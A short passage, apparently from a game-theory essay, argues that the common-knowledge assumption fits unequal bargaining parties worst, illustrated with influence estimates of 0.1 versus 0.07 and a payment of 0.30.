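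Common knowledge is the assumption that fits unequal parties worst. Each side must know both influences and both ratios, and know that the other knows them. A weaker party that can't tell whether the stronger one will pay is unlikely to know that the stronger party estimates its influence at 0.1 rather than 0.07. At 0.07, the stronger party would no longer agree to pay 0.30, and the weaker party would pay 1 and get nothing in return.
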